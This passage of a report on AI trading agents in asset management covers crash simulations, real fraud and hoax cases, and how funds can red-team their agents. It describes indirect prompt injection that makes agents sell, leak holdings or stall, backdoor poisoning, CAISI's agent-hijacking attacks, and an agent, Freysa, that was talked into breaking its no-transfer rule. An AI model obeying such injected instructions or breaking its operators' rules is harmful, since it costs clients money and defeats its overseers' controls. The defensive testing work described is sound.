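Wang and Saxena then added controls that ran in ordinary software, without calling the language model. An order freeze stopped the agents from sending new orders for ten minutes if the price fell within one minute by more than three standard deviations of normal price changes. Hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. A separate rule required a second source before an agent could act on a headline.

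The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Ten-minute sale by another trader | Larger, faster sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
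| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the freeze and the hard limits prevented every crash caused by the agents and kept the agents from deepening the larger fall. Most of this effect came from the freeze. With hard limits alone, 6% of headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Requiring a second source worked against the headline but not against falling prices, and in practice a second outlet may copy the first.

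The effect of a loss limit depended heavily on what the agent did when it reached the limit. An ordinary stop-loss sells the position at a set loss. With a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents to their own thresholds. A limit that only stops trading avoids this chain reaction.

The freeze also interrupts normal trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5.

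When the stock's true value fell by 8% in the simulation, agents without controls pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their clients did worse than if they had held on. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulated value traders always know what the stock is worth, which nobody does in a real crisis. A real fund that can't sell for ten minutes after bad news may miss the best price it will get.

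### Would it happen with a large manager's orders?

Whether the false headline caused a crash depended on how the agents traded. This table shows how often it did when Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into two orders | 13–17% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
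| Each agent decides on its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents use a mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Agents follow five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |

Most changes raised the number of agents needed for a crash without preventing one. The timing of decisions mattered most, but with 600 agents on different cycles, 97% of runs still crashed. Mixing the three models made little difference because all of them sold in response to this headline. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agentic accounts that Robinhood reported by September 2026, though those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same stock and react alike.

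The result held when Luna made each decision live in the ten minutes after the headline, instead of the simulation using measured probabilities. With live decisions, 200 agents caused a crash in 9 of 10 runs, and 400 agents caused one in all five runs. The results for price falls are less certain because they rest on only nine answers per situation. When the researchers resampled these answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

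A large manager would normally sell much more slowly than any of these agents. At $100 a share, the invented fund's $15 million sale is 150,000 shares. Selling them evenly over a 6.5-hour trading day, at 6.4 shares a second, would lower the price in this market by about 8 cents, while selling them over four minutes would lower it by nearly $8. Gradual selling protects much less if many funds read the same story. Forty such funds selling on the same day would lower the price by about 3%, even if each spread its sale evenly over the day.

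The simulation leaves out broker checks, which would probably stop a fund's order if it were far too large. They would be less effective against 400 retail agents that each sell 300 shares they own, because each order looks normal. The simulation therefore fits retail accounts better than institutional funds, where a person or a separate trading system often handles the model's orders before they reach the market.

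The other traders are also much simpler than real ones. They don't read the headline, learn from earlier crashes or run out of money. Replacing them with language models wouldn't necessarily make the simulation more realistic. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that such traders vary less than people and don't reliably produce the large price bubbles seen in experiments with human traders.

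In the tests of the freeze and hard limits, every agent had these controls. If only half of 400 agents had them, the other 200 could probably still cause a crash, since 200 agents caused one in 92% of the original runs. A fund with an order freeze would avoid selling at the bottom, but the shares it held would still lose value while the other agents sold.

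## Case reports: altered models, false news and misused agents

The best-documented failure of model security at an asset manager occurred at Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager in New York that uses computer models to forecast securities prices and decide what to buy and sell for its clients. The SEC found that an employee had made unauthorized changes to some of those models, which were not language models, and that the firm had known for years that its models were poorly protected.

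### Two Sigma's parameter database

The findings come from an SEC order, announced on 16 January 2025, that settled charges against two affiliated Two Sigma companies (SEC, 2025). The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court has tested them.

Two Sigma kept its model code in a protected file. The parameters of its machine-learning models had grown too large for that file, so the firm had moved them to a database that many employees could edit. This left the most sensitive part of the models outside that protection, because anyone who can edit the parameters can change a forecast without touching the code, as the intruder did at the invented fund.

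Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. In May 2022, somebody accidentally overwrote parameters in the database, a further warning that someone could also change them dishonestly. The firm had a ticket system for requesting changes, but requests were carried out without review. The tickets therefore provided a useful record of what had been requested, but no evidence that a second person had agreed with the change.

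Two Sigma discovered in August 2023 that an employee had made unauthorised changes to 14 live models. In October it told investors that the employee's manipulation had cost clients about $170 million (ThinkAdvisor, *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors*, 2025).

That figure covers only the clients who lost money. According to the SEC's order, the changes earned some funds more than $400 million and cost others about $165 million. Clients as a group were therefore at least $235 million better off, so someone watching only the firm's total returns would have had no reason to suspect tampering. But an investor in a losing fund gets nothing from another fund's gains. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the investigation, and each of the two companies agreed to pay a $45 million penalty.

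The $90 million in penalties covered a second violation as well as the database failure. The SEC found that Two Sigma had required departing staff to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, which could expose or discourage whistleblowers. This has some bearing on security, because the people who know that a database is open to everyone are mostly those who work with it. If management ignores them, a regulator may be the only other place they can report the problem.

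### The case against the employee

The order doesn't settle whether the employee committed fraud. On 11 September 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of Jian Wu, who had built models at the firm, on charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). The SEC filed a civil suit the same day (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The two cases cover essentially the same alleged conduct, according to the West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud*, so neither independently confirms the other.

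The table separates the main claims by how firmly anyone has established them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma knew of the weakness by March 2019 and waited until August 2023 to fix it | SEC, against the firm | Finding in a settlement |
| An employee changed more than a dozen models without authorisation | SEC, against the firm | Finding in a settlement to which the employee was not a party |
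| Wu made at least 14 models copy the forecasts of other models | SEC, against Wu | Allegation |
| Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform in use | U.S. Attorney's Office | Allegation |
| Wu changed parameters again to hide what he had done | U.S. Attorney's Office | Allegation |
| Researchers commonly changed their own models without approval | Wu, in a court filing of December 2023 | His claim |

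A firm that combines many models depends on them being different, so one model copying another's forecasts can make the combined forecast less accurate. Suppose a firm averages the forecasts of three models, A, B and C, whose errors are independent and have the same variance σ². The average has an error variance of σ² ÷ 3, or about 0.33σ². If C secretly copies A, the average becomes (2A + B) ÷ 3, and its error variance rises to (4 + 1)σ² ÷ 9, or about 0.56σ². The typical error is 29% larger, and the firm gives A's forecasts twice the weight it intended.

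A check of C's accuracy would find nothing wrong, because C is as accurate as A. To find the problem, the firm would have to compare C's forecasts with those of its other models. The example also suggests why the same tampering could make money for one fund and lose it for another, since doubling the weight on A is profitable where A is right. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

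Prosecutors allege that the deception brought Wu about $23 million in pay for 2022. He said he had earned $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021. If the allegations are true, his incentives differed greatly from those of an outsider who plants a false story. His employer paid him directly for models that looked original, so he did not need to bet against a share, move its price or find a buyer for stolen code, and the clients' losses would have been a side effect.

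Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In the December 2023 filing, made before he was charged, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions. The SEC's findings support him on the controls but don't show whether he meant to deceive anyone. If researchers routinely changed live models without approval, prosecutors may find intent harder to prove. Evidence that he tried to cover up earlier changes would weaken that defence considerably.

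He also blamed a feud between the firm's two founders. According to ThinkAdvisor, Two Sigma reported in March 2023 that the dispute was affecting employees' ability to do important research and engineering work. The West Side Spirit calls the feud unrelated to the case. The feud may help explain the slow repair in 2023, but it does not explain why the firm did nothing in 2019 unless it was already causing trouble then.

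Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and there appear to be no later public reports of an arrest, plea or verdict. Such cases can fail, as when a Manhattan federal jury quickly acquitted a trader whom prosecutors had accused of stealing code from a former employer (Brush, 2026, *Quant Trader Acquitted Of Stealing Lucrative Trade Secrets*).

### The Emulex hoax

An outsider can change a fund's trades by spreading false news. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student in California, sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a technology company, at an average of $80, meaning he sold borrowed shares and hoped to buy them back for less. The price instead rose above $113, leaving him down more than $97,000.

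Jakob then emailed a false press release to Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had recently worked. In it, he claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would report a loss instead of a profit. According to the SEC (2000), Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August, and a news service repeated its claims in a headline at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares were traded and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, a drop of 59%. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false. Trading resumed later that day, and the share closed at $105.75.

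The 43 minutes between the release and the headline suggest that most traders either didn't see the release or didn't act until a news service repeated it. Several news organisations republished the story, so anyone who required two sources before trading would have found them, but every report originated with Jakob.

Jakob closed his short position just before the halt and made about $54,000, which implies that he bought the shares back at around $62. At $43 he would have made $111,000, so he collected only about half of the possible gain even though he knew what was happening. He made much more on the recovery, buying 3,500 shares within minutes and selling them on 28 August for a profit of more than $186,000. An attacker can therefore profit without placing a bet before the false story appears, and an investigator who looks only at people who bet on the fall could miss one who bought afterwards.

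His total profit of about $241,000 was roughly one ten-thousandth of the $2.2 billion in market value that Emulex temporarily lost. The SEC sued him six days after the hoax, and he pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports a sentence of 44 months in prison, an order to give up about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, and a further penalty of $102,642.

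Neither SEC account mentions automated trading. Some of the sales may have come from stop-loss orders, which trigger automatically, but the public record doesn't show how many. The hoax shows that a false story could wipe out more than half of a company's value long before any fund used a language model. In the test by Wang and Saxena described earlier, all three modern models sold on the same release.

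### Hacked accounts and a mistaken headline

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a US news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. If the hackers' aim was political, they did not need to profit from the fall.

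Many commentators blamed trading programs that read headlines. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, and a person who turned on a television would have seen no sign of an explosion. But prices can also fall fast for other reasons, such as stop-loss orders and a shortage of buyers in a volatile market. The price record doesn't show who sold or why, so how much of the fall came from programs reacting to the tweet can't be determined from it.

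A more recent hack is better documented because it led to a conviction. On 9 January 2024 an intruder used the SEC's account on X, formerly Twitter, to falsely announce that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC regained control of the account and corrected the post. Eric Council Jr., an Alabama man who had taken over the phone number linked to the account, pleaded guilty and received a 14-month sentence in 2025. Much crypto trading is automated, but again that doesn't establish which trades reacted to the post.

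False news can also start with a mistake. On 7 April 2025, social media accounts and then news outlets reported that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in its new tariffs. US shares swung from steep losses to a gain of more than 3% within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the report. A fund that bought on the headline lost money just as it would have on a planted story. The role of automated trading is unclear here too.

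Both of these stories soon came true. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds the day after the false post, and the president announced a 90-day pause two days after the false headline. A filter that rejected implausible news would probably have let both through. Checking the sender would not have stopped the bitcoin story either, because the post came from the SEC's own account. To catch it, a fund would have had to look for the approval in a separate official channel, such as the SEC's website, and so trade later than anyone who didn't.

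### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies can influence a fund's models without saying anything false, by choosing words that software scores favourably. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used download records from the SEC's public archive of company reports to estimate what share of each company's readers were programs. Companies with more machine readers tended to publish reports that were easier for programs to process.

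The researchers also found that companies changed their wording. Early programs for reading financial text often counted negative words, using general-purpose lists that treated ordinary accounting terms such as "liability" and "tax" as bad news. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on the words in the new list, compared with words that only an older, general list counted as negative. This comparison makes the result more convincing, because a company that just had better news to report should have used fewer negative words of both kinds.

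Executives seem to have adapted their speech as well. At companies with more machine readers, they spoke to investors in tones that voice-analysis software rated more favourably.

The effect on any one score may be small, but in the linear model used earlier, lowering the news tone by 0.02 was enough to turn a buy into a sell. Careful wording in a company report could similarly turn a sell into a buy, even if every statement was accurate.

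The usual defences against false news don't work here, because the report is genuine, it comes from the right source, and a second copy will contain the same words. A fund can compare the tone of a report with the company's cash flow and debt, which are harder to improve through word choice. It is less certain that the companies intended to influence software, because Cao and colleagues measured a pattern across many companies, not any one company's motives. Some may have adopted the new list to make their reports sound better to people as well.

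Today's language models interpret whole passages, so swapping a few listed words should affect their scores less than it affected those of programs that only counted such words. But a company can now run a draft through the same commercial models that funds use and keep rewriting it until the score improves. This would resemble the black-box attacks described earlier, except that the company has every right to edit the document.

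### Crypto agents that lost real money

Most of the trading agents publicly known to have lost real money dealt in crypto. Software can hold crypto assets directly, and no bank can reverse a transfer once it is made. Na and colleagues cite two losses of more than $100,000 each as evidence that attacks on trading agents happen in practice. The two cases differ considerably, and at least one may not be the kind of attack they had in mind.

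The first case involves AIXBT, an AI system that comments on crypto markets on X. On 18 March 2025, an agent connected with it transferred 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, out of a wallet called Simulacrum. Na and colleagues describe this as adversarial input that steered an agent into sending funds to an attacker. But according to the title of the AI Incident Database entry they cite, the fraudulent prompts came through the AIXBT dashboard, the control panel its operators use. The project's developer also said that an intruder had accessed the dashboard and that nobody had manipulated the AI itself.

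If so, the theft relied on unauthorized access to the dashboard, whose commands the agent was built to obey. The intruder did not have to trick the agent with an instruction hidden in a post. Filtering out every suspicious post would therefore not have helped, but a stronger login or a limit on transfers could have prevented or reduced the theft. Even this reading is tentative, because the database entry calls the prompts "alleged" and the agent "purported", and much of the public account comes from the project itself.

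A game provides a clearer example of manipulated input. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa told it never to give away its prize fund and charged members of the public a fee for each message they sent to persuade it otherwise. The 482nd message succeeded, and the agent paid out about $47,000. The winner had the same access as every other player. This wasn't theft, since the developers had invited the attempts, but the surrounding software allowed the agent to break an explicit rule against the transfer.

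The second loss that Na and colleagues cite appears to have been a mistake. In 2026 the crypto news site Cointelegraph reported that an OpenAI employee's agent had "accidentally" sent $442,000 to someone who was begging for money. Na and colleagues treat this as an unguarded action rather than an attack, but the agent was responding to a request, and a dishonest request might have had the same result. A cap on transfers, enforced outside the model, would have limited the loss in either case.

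None of these agents managed money for an institution. An asset manager's agent would normally send orders to a broker, while a separate company, the custodian, would hold the fund's assets. An attacker who took control of such an agent could make it buy or sell the wrong shares but usually couldn't make it send them money. They would have to profit from changes in market prices, as Jakob did, which requires capital and leaves a record of trades.

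### Possible, but how often?

One verified case is enough to prove that something can happen. The Emulex case proves that a single false press release can halve a share price. If the SEC's findings are right, the Two Sigma case proves that an employee of a sophisticated asset manager can alter live models without approval. The experiments cannot establish this much because they assume that the attacker already has the necessary access. Two Sigma's database shows one way a real person could have had that access.

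We can't calculate how often such incidents happen because neither the number of incidents nor the number of funds or agents that could have had one is available. One public case a year among 1,000 funds could mean two incidents, or one for every 500 funds, if half of all incidents become public. It could also mean 20 incidents, or one for every 50 funds, if only 5% become public.

The cases that become public are also unusual. The false stories above moved prices sharply and could be disproved within minutes or hours. Wu's alleged changes came to light only after nearly two years, at a firm with enough specialists to untangle them. A quieter attack, such as the typical one in the experiment with altered headlines, may never come to light.

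An increase in reports doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying risk has grown. Na and colleagues say that incidents involving autonomous agents are being reported more and more often, but this could be because more agents control money or more people are watching them. Insider cases could also increase even if misconduct stayed the same, since ThinkAdvisor reads the charges against Wu as a sign that federal prosecutors are looking more closely at individual model builders.

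Freysa is a rare case in which the number of attempts is known, and one of the 482 succeeded. That rate is hard to apply to a fund's agent. Players could learn from earlier failures, so the last message presumably had a better chance than the first. Funds also don't usually publish their agent's rules and invite outsiders to try to break them.

A fund's own clean history is weak evidence too. If the chance of an incident were 26% a year, a fund would have about a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one, so ten clean years are good evidence only against rates higher than that. This calculation also assumes that the fund would have noticed an incident. Two Sigma had known about its weak controls for more than four years when it discovered that someone had changed the models.

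## Adversarial testing and validation

A lack of past incidents is weak evidence that a model is secure, so a fund has to attack its own models to learn how they behave under attack. Backtesting can't replace these tests because past data mostly contain conditions that weren't designed to fool the model, and it misses hidden triggers for the same reason.

A backtest can favour the more vulnerable system. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the agent that lost about half its return to false news had earned 7.81% without a news feed and 11.59% with genuine news. A fund comparing those backtests would have added the feed, but with false stories the agent earned less than it had with no news. One month of returns could be luck, but the change in risk is clearer. Genuine news alone raised the agent's largest holding in a single stock from 39% to 80% of its portfolio, which would make a false story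 about that stock very expensive.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, that models optimised only for accuracy tend to resist attacks less well. They recommend comparing systems on accuracy and resistance together. Suppose model A earns 8% a year normally and 3% under attack, model B earns 7% and 6%, and model C earns 6% and 5%. The fund can discard C, because B earns more in both cases. A is better than B only if the chance of an attack in a given year is below 25%, but a fund that relied on a backtest alone would always choose A.

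### The steps of a test

The invented fund could test its trading agent as follows:

1. Choose the threat. The fund picks an outsider who wants the agent to sell and can hide instructions in a tenth of the posts it reads.
2. Fix a clean run. The fund replays 60 recent trading days on a copy of the agent, notes the versions of the model, prompts, data and tools, and stores every decision and order.
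3. Run the matched attack. It replays the same days from the same holdings and cash, changing only the posts.
4. Measure the changed decisions, the changed orders and the money gained or lost.
5. Repair the weakness, preferably in ordinary software outside the model.
6. Repeat the attack on the repaired agent, then try new attacks designed to get around the repair.
7. Retest after any change of model, prompt, data source or tool.

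For the first step, a fund can use the NIST taxonomy as a checklist. It lists attacks on predictive and generative AI separately, so a fund that uses both kinds of model needs both lists. NIST warns on the document's web page, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), that the first page of the index of attacks contains an error, so a fund should check its list against the main text. The table lists tests for seven of the attack types.

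| Attack type | What the fund's testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Shift the forecasting model's inputs within a set limit | Forecasts that change from buy to sell |
| Data poisoning | Retrain a copy of the model with some false records | Changes in its forecasts on genuine data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Retrain a copy with a trigger phrase, then use the phrase | Difference in output with and without the phrase |
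| Model poisoning | Change a parameter in a copy | Whether the fund's checks catch it before the next order |
| Model extraction | Query the model with an ordinary user's permissions | How well the resulting imitation predicts the fund's trades |
| Indirect prompt injection | Add instructions to documents in a copy of the feed | Changed orders, leaked data and delays |
| Energy-latency attack | Send expensive requests just before the market opens | Time until the agent or its fallback can trade |

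Tests of indirect prompt injection need three measures because hidden instructions can change a model's answers, disrupt its work or leak data. Vassilev and colleagues describe instructions that make a model carry out a long task before it replies, forbid it from using one of its tools, or make it send private data to an outside address. A test that counted only false sales would miss an agent that disclosed the fund's holdings to the attacker.

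The clean run must use the same agent as the attacked run. Yan and colleagues reported that an agent with a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.83% under false news, close to the clean baseline, but the only clean runs in that comparison came from a different agent. The fixed-sequence agent also had only 27% of its money invested on average, which alone could explain a small loss.

The fund should do the clean run twice, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. If 2 of the eligible decisions change to sales in the second clean run, about 2 of the attack's apparent successes would probably have happened without it.

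### Nine changed decisions out of 45

In the clean run, suppose the agent sells on 15 of the 60 days. That leaves 45 eligible days, and the attack turns 9 of them into sales, a success rate of 20%. Another 45 days would probably give a different figure. The usual 95% interval contains every true rate p that is close enough to the measured rate:

|0.20 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 45)

This gives a range of roughly 11% to 34% for the attack's success rate.

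The formula also treats the 45 days as independent, but Na and colleagues point out that results on consecutive trading days can be correlated. The same story may stay in the news all week, and an agent that discounts it on Monday will probably discount it on Tuesday. If the 45 days are nine five-day weeks, with a correlation of 0.5 between days in the same week, they carry about as much information as 15 independent days, and the interval widens to about 7% to 45%. Replaying the same 45 days three times would show how much the model's answers vary, but would not produce 135 independent days. To narrow the interval, the fund needs to test other months and other stocks.

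If all 45 trials failed, the attack's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%, because an attack with that rate would fail 45 times in a row about 4% of the time. Dividing three by the number of independent trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, so the fund would need about 300 trials without a success to bring it down to 1%.

The success rate also leaves out the 15 days on which the agent was already selling. If the attack stops 3 of those sales, perhaps because the agent treats the odd wording as suspicious, total sales rise only from 15 to 21. Na and colleagues also measured this net change. In two of their designs, an attack meant to make Qwen3 buy instead made it buy less often.

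The fund should measure financial losses separately from the number of false sales. Suppose 4 of the 9 false sales produce no order, because the fund holds none of the stock or the order exceeds a limit. Of the other five, four lose $15,000, $25,000, $40,000 and $400,000, and one makes $30,000. The net loss is $450,000, or $10,000 per eligible day, but most of it comes from a single day. The fund should therefore report the largest loss and the size of the orders alongside the average. With only five changed orders, the average could easily be several times higher or lower in the next test.

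*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes a similar point about combining different kinds of harm. CAISI tried to make hijacked office agents perform five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but much more often for some tasks than others. For the fund, an instruction that rarely works but empties a position may matter more than one that often changes a $50,000 order.

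### Repair and retest

Suppose the fund adds a rule that removes instructions from posts, and the same attack then changes only 2 of the 45 decisions. The interval for the new rate is about 1% to 15%, which overlaps slightly with the old one. But both runs used the same days, so the fund can compare them day by day. If the 2 remaining successes were among the original 9, seven days improved and none got worse. If the rule had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Matching the days therefore lets the fund detect an improvement that it might miss with two unrelated samples of 45.

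The fund must also check whether the repair harms the agent's normal performance. A filter that removes every post containing a command may remove genuine warnings to sell, so the fund needs to test the repaired agent again both with and without the attack.

Vassilev and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it. Many defences look strong at first and then fail quickly against attacks their designers had not foreseen. The person who built the filter may find it hard to try wholeheartedly to break it, so the fund might pay a second person for each way they find around it.

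Retesting matters because test results apply only to the combination of model, prompt and data sources tested, as the differences between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 showed. A new prompt may undo a fix, and a new data source may give outsiders a new way in. Full retests after every small edit would be expensive, but the fund can run a fixed set of attacks automatically after each change and search for new attacks only after larger changes. If a supplier suddenly withdraws a model, the fund can run the fixed set on the replacement before letting it propose orders.

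### An attacker who adapts

The interval of 11% to 34% applies to one attack on days like those in the test, and a real attacker can try others. CAISI tested agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The strongest existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

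The testers developed the attacks on some office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside, so the result doesn't just reflect luck on familiar tasks. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, workplace chat and personal banking settings. None of the settings involved investing, and the model is now old, so 81% is not an estimate for a current trading agent. But any sampling interval around the original 11% would have missed the danger, because the uncertainty was about which attack to expect.

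A fund that develops its own attacks should separate its days in the same way. Suppose its testers try 20 attacks, each with a true success rate of 20%, on the same 45 days. If the results vary independently, the best attack will appear to succeed about 31% of the time by luck. Measuring that attack on new days removes this upward bias. Testing only known attacks causes the opposite error, because it underestimates what an attacker can do.

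Attackers can also repeat an attack. When CAISI tried each of its five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, the rate would have come close to 100%, so some tasks were evidently much harder to achieve than others. At the fund, an attack with a 20% chance of success each day would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in a five-day week, if the days were independent. Even a 7% daily chance, which zero successes in 45 trials can't rule out, would give a 30% chance over the week.

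CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes how more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and found at least one successful attack on each. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was less common. Few asset managers could search for attacks on this scale, but a small fund can use such results to choose a model, then spend its own testing budget on what the competition didn't cover, such as the fund's prompts, news filters and order limits.

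Testing cannot prove that an agent is safe from attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can bring that behaviour out. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can close off the easier attacks and make the rest require more resources than many attackers have. The fund therefore needs limits that hold even when an attack on the model succeeds.

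### Validation, red-teaming and penetration testing

Besides adversarial testing, a firm can commission validation, which independently checks that a model does what it is meant to do under expected conditions, and a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into the firm itself.

| | Validation | Red-teaming a model | Penetration testing the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model work as intended? | Can someone make it give a wrong answer? | Can someone reach the model, its data or its orders? |
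| Testers work on | Model design, data and past results | A copy of the model or agent | Networks, accounts, software and sometimes staff |
| Possible finding | Forecasts fail when prices are volatile | A hidden instruction causes a sale | An ordinary account can edit model parameters |
| Possible blind spot | Inputs that somebody chose to cause an error | A stolen password | A false story in a genuine news feed |

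The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation. Experts examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it still works as conditions change. Validation normally comes before first use. If a firm urgently needs a model before then, it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. When a supplier won't reveal its code or data, the firm can still compare the model's forecasts with results.

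All three kinds of test could have helped at Two Sigma in different ways. Validators could have found the copied forecasts that the SEC alleges, but only by comparing models. Red-teamers who fed false news into the models would probably have learned nothing about the parameter database. A penetration tester who started with an ordinary employee's account might have reached the database within a day, while one who started outside the building might never have reached it, so the fund should ask for tests from both starting points.

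Finding the problem would not have been enough, because Two Sigma left a known weakness unrepaired for years. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise and independence to criticise a model and enough standing to get it changed. That standing was evidently missing at Two Sigma. A test report should therefore list who must fix each weakness, by when, and who can stop the model if the deadline is missed.

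### Which asset managers must test

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers managers of ordinary retail funds and most managers of hedge funds and other alternative funds, but exempts the smallest alternative fund managers. Firms under its full testing rules, except those with fewer than ten staff and very low turnover, must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The methods it lists include vulnerability scans, code reviews, scenario tests and penetration tests. DORA doesn't specifically mention data poisoning or prompt injection, so a manager could complete a conventional annual test without checking how its AI agent handles a false document.

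DORA also requires firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In this harder exercise, testers imitate a realistic attacker on live systems. The selection criteria mainly target large banks, payment firms, exchanges, clearing houses and insurers. An authority can select an asset manager, but most asset managers will probably never have to do the test.

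The EU's algorithmic-trading rules apply to firms whose software decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. Under the detailed standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must test an algorithm before using it or changing it substantially. It must also check that the algorithm won't disrupt the market and will still work under stress. Each year the firm must also validate its trading systems, test them at twice their highest volume of the previous six months, and carry out penetration tests.

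These rules cover investment firms, including managers of individual client portfolios. They generally don't cover fund managers unless they are direct members of an exchange. A fund that sends its orders through a broker may therefore have no such duty, although the broker does. The broker's tests can show that its order limits work, but not whether a false story caused the order.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance that had been in force since 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It does not cover independent asset managers, even those that manage far more than that for clients, but it may cover a large bank's asset-management arm. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may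 act, however, if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so if a large bank owned the invented fund, the guidance would apply to the forecasting model but not to the agent that reads news and proposes orders. The bank's general risk controls would still have to cover the agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance to national banks. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to seek public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

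Independent US managers still have legal duties to their clients, as the SEC's penalties against Two Sigma show. But that case concerned a weakness the firm already knew about, and it gives little guidance on how often a manager should test an agent for undiscovered weaknesses.

### Outside testers and secret strategies

An outside tester has seen how other firms' systems fail and has less reason to protect a colleague's design. A small fund may also have nobody who can both build its agent and attack it convincingly. But a useful test may reveal what the fund is about to trade, and a dishonest tester could then trade first.

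The fund can withhold much of this and still get a useful test. To check whether false posts change the agent's decisions, a tester can use invented holdings, old prices and a copy of the agent that cannot contact a broker. To check whether an outsider can reach the parameter database, a penetration tester can try to read a dummy file stored there instead of the parameters. Employees can run the white-box tests that require the real parameters, with someone from outside the model's team in charge.

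Restricting access also weakens the evidence. A tester who has two weeks and no knowledge of the prompts may fail where a former employee would succeed, so the report should state what the testers knew and how long they tried. Outside testers make the most sense for the news feed and the network, which strangers will attack anyway. For the parameters, the fund might bring in an outsider every few years to check the employees' work. DORA similarly requires firms that use their own staff for threat-led tests to hire external testers for every third test, and large banks under direct European Central Bank supervision must always use external testers.

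The contract should also cover the tester's suppliers. If the tester uses a hosted language model to design attacks, the fund's prompts and documents may end up on a third company's computers. The final report needs similar protection, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would save an attacker most of the work.

### When a test reaches real systems

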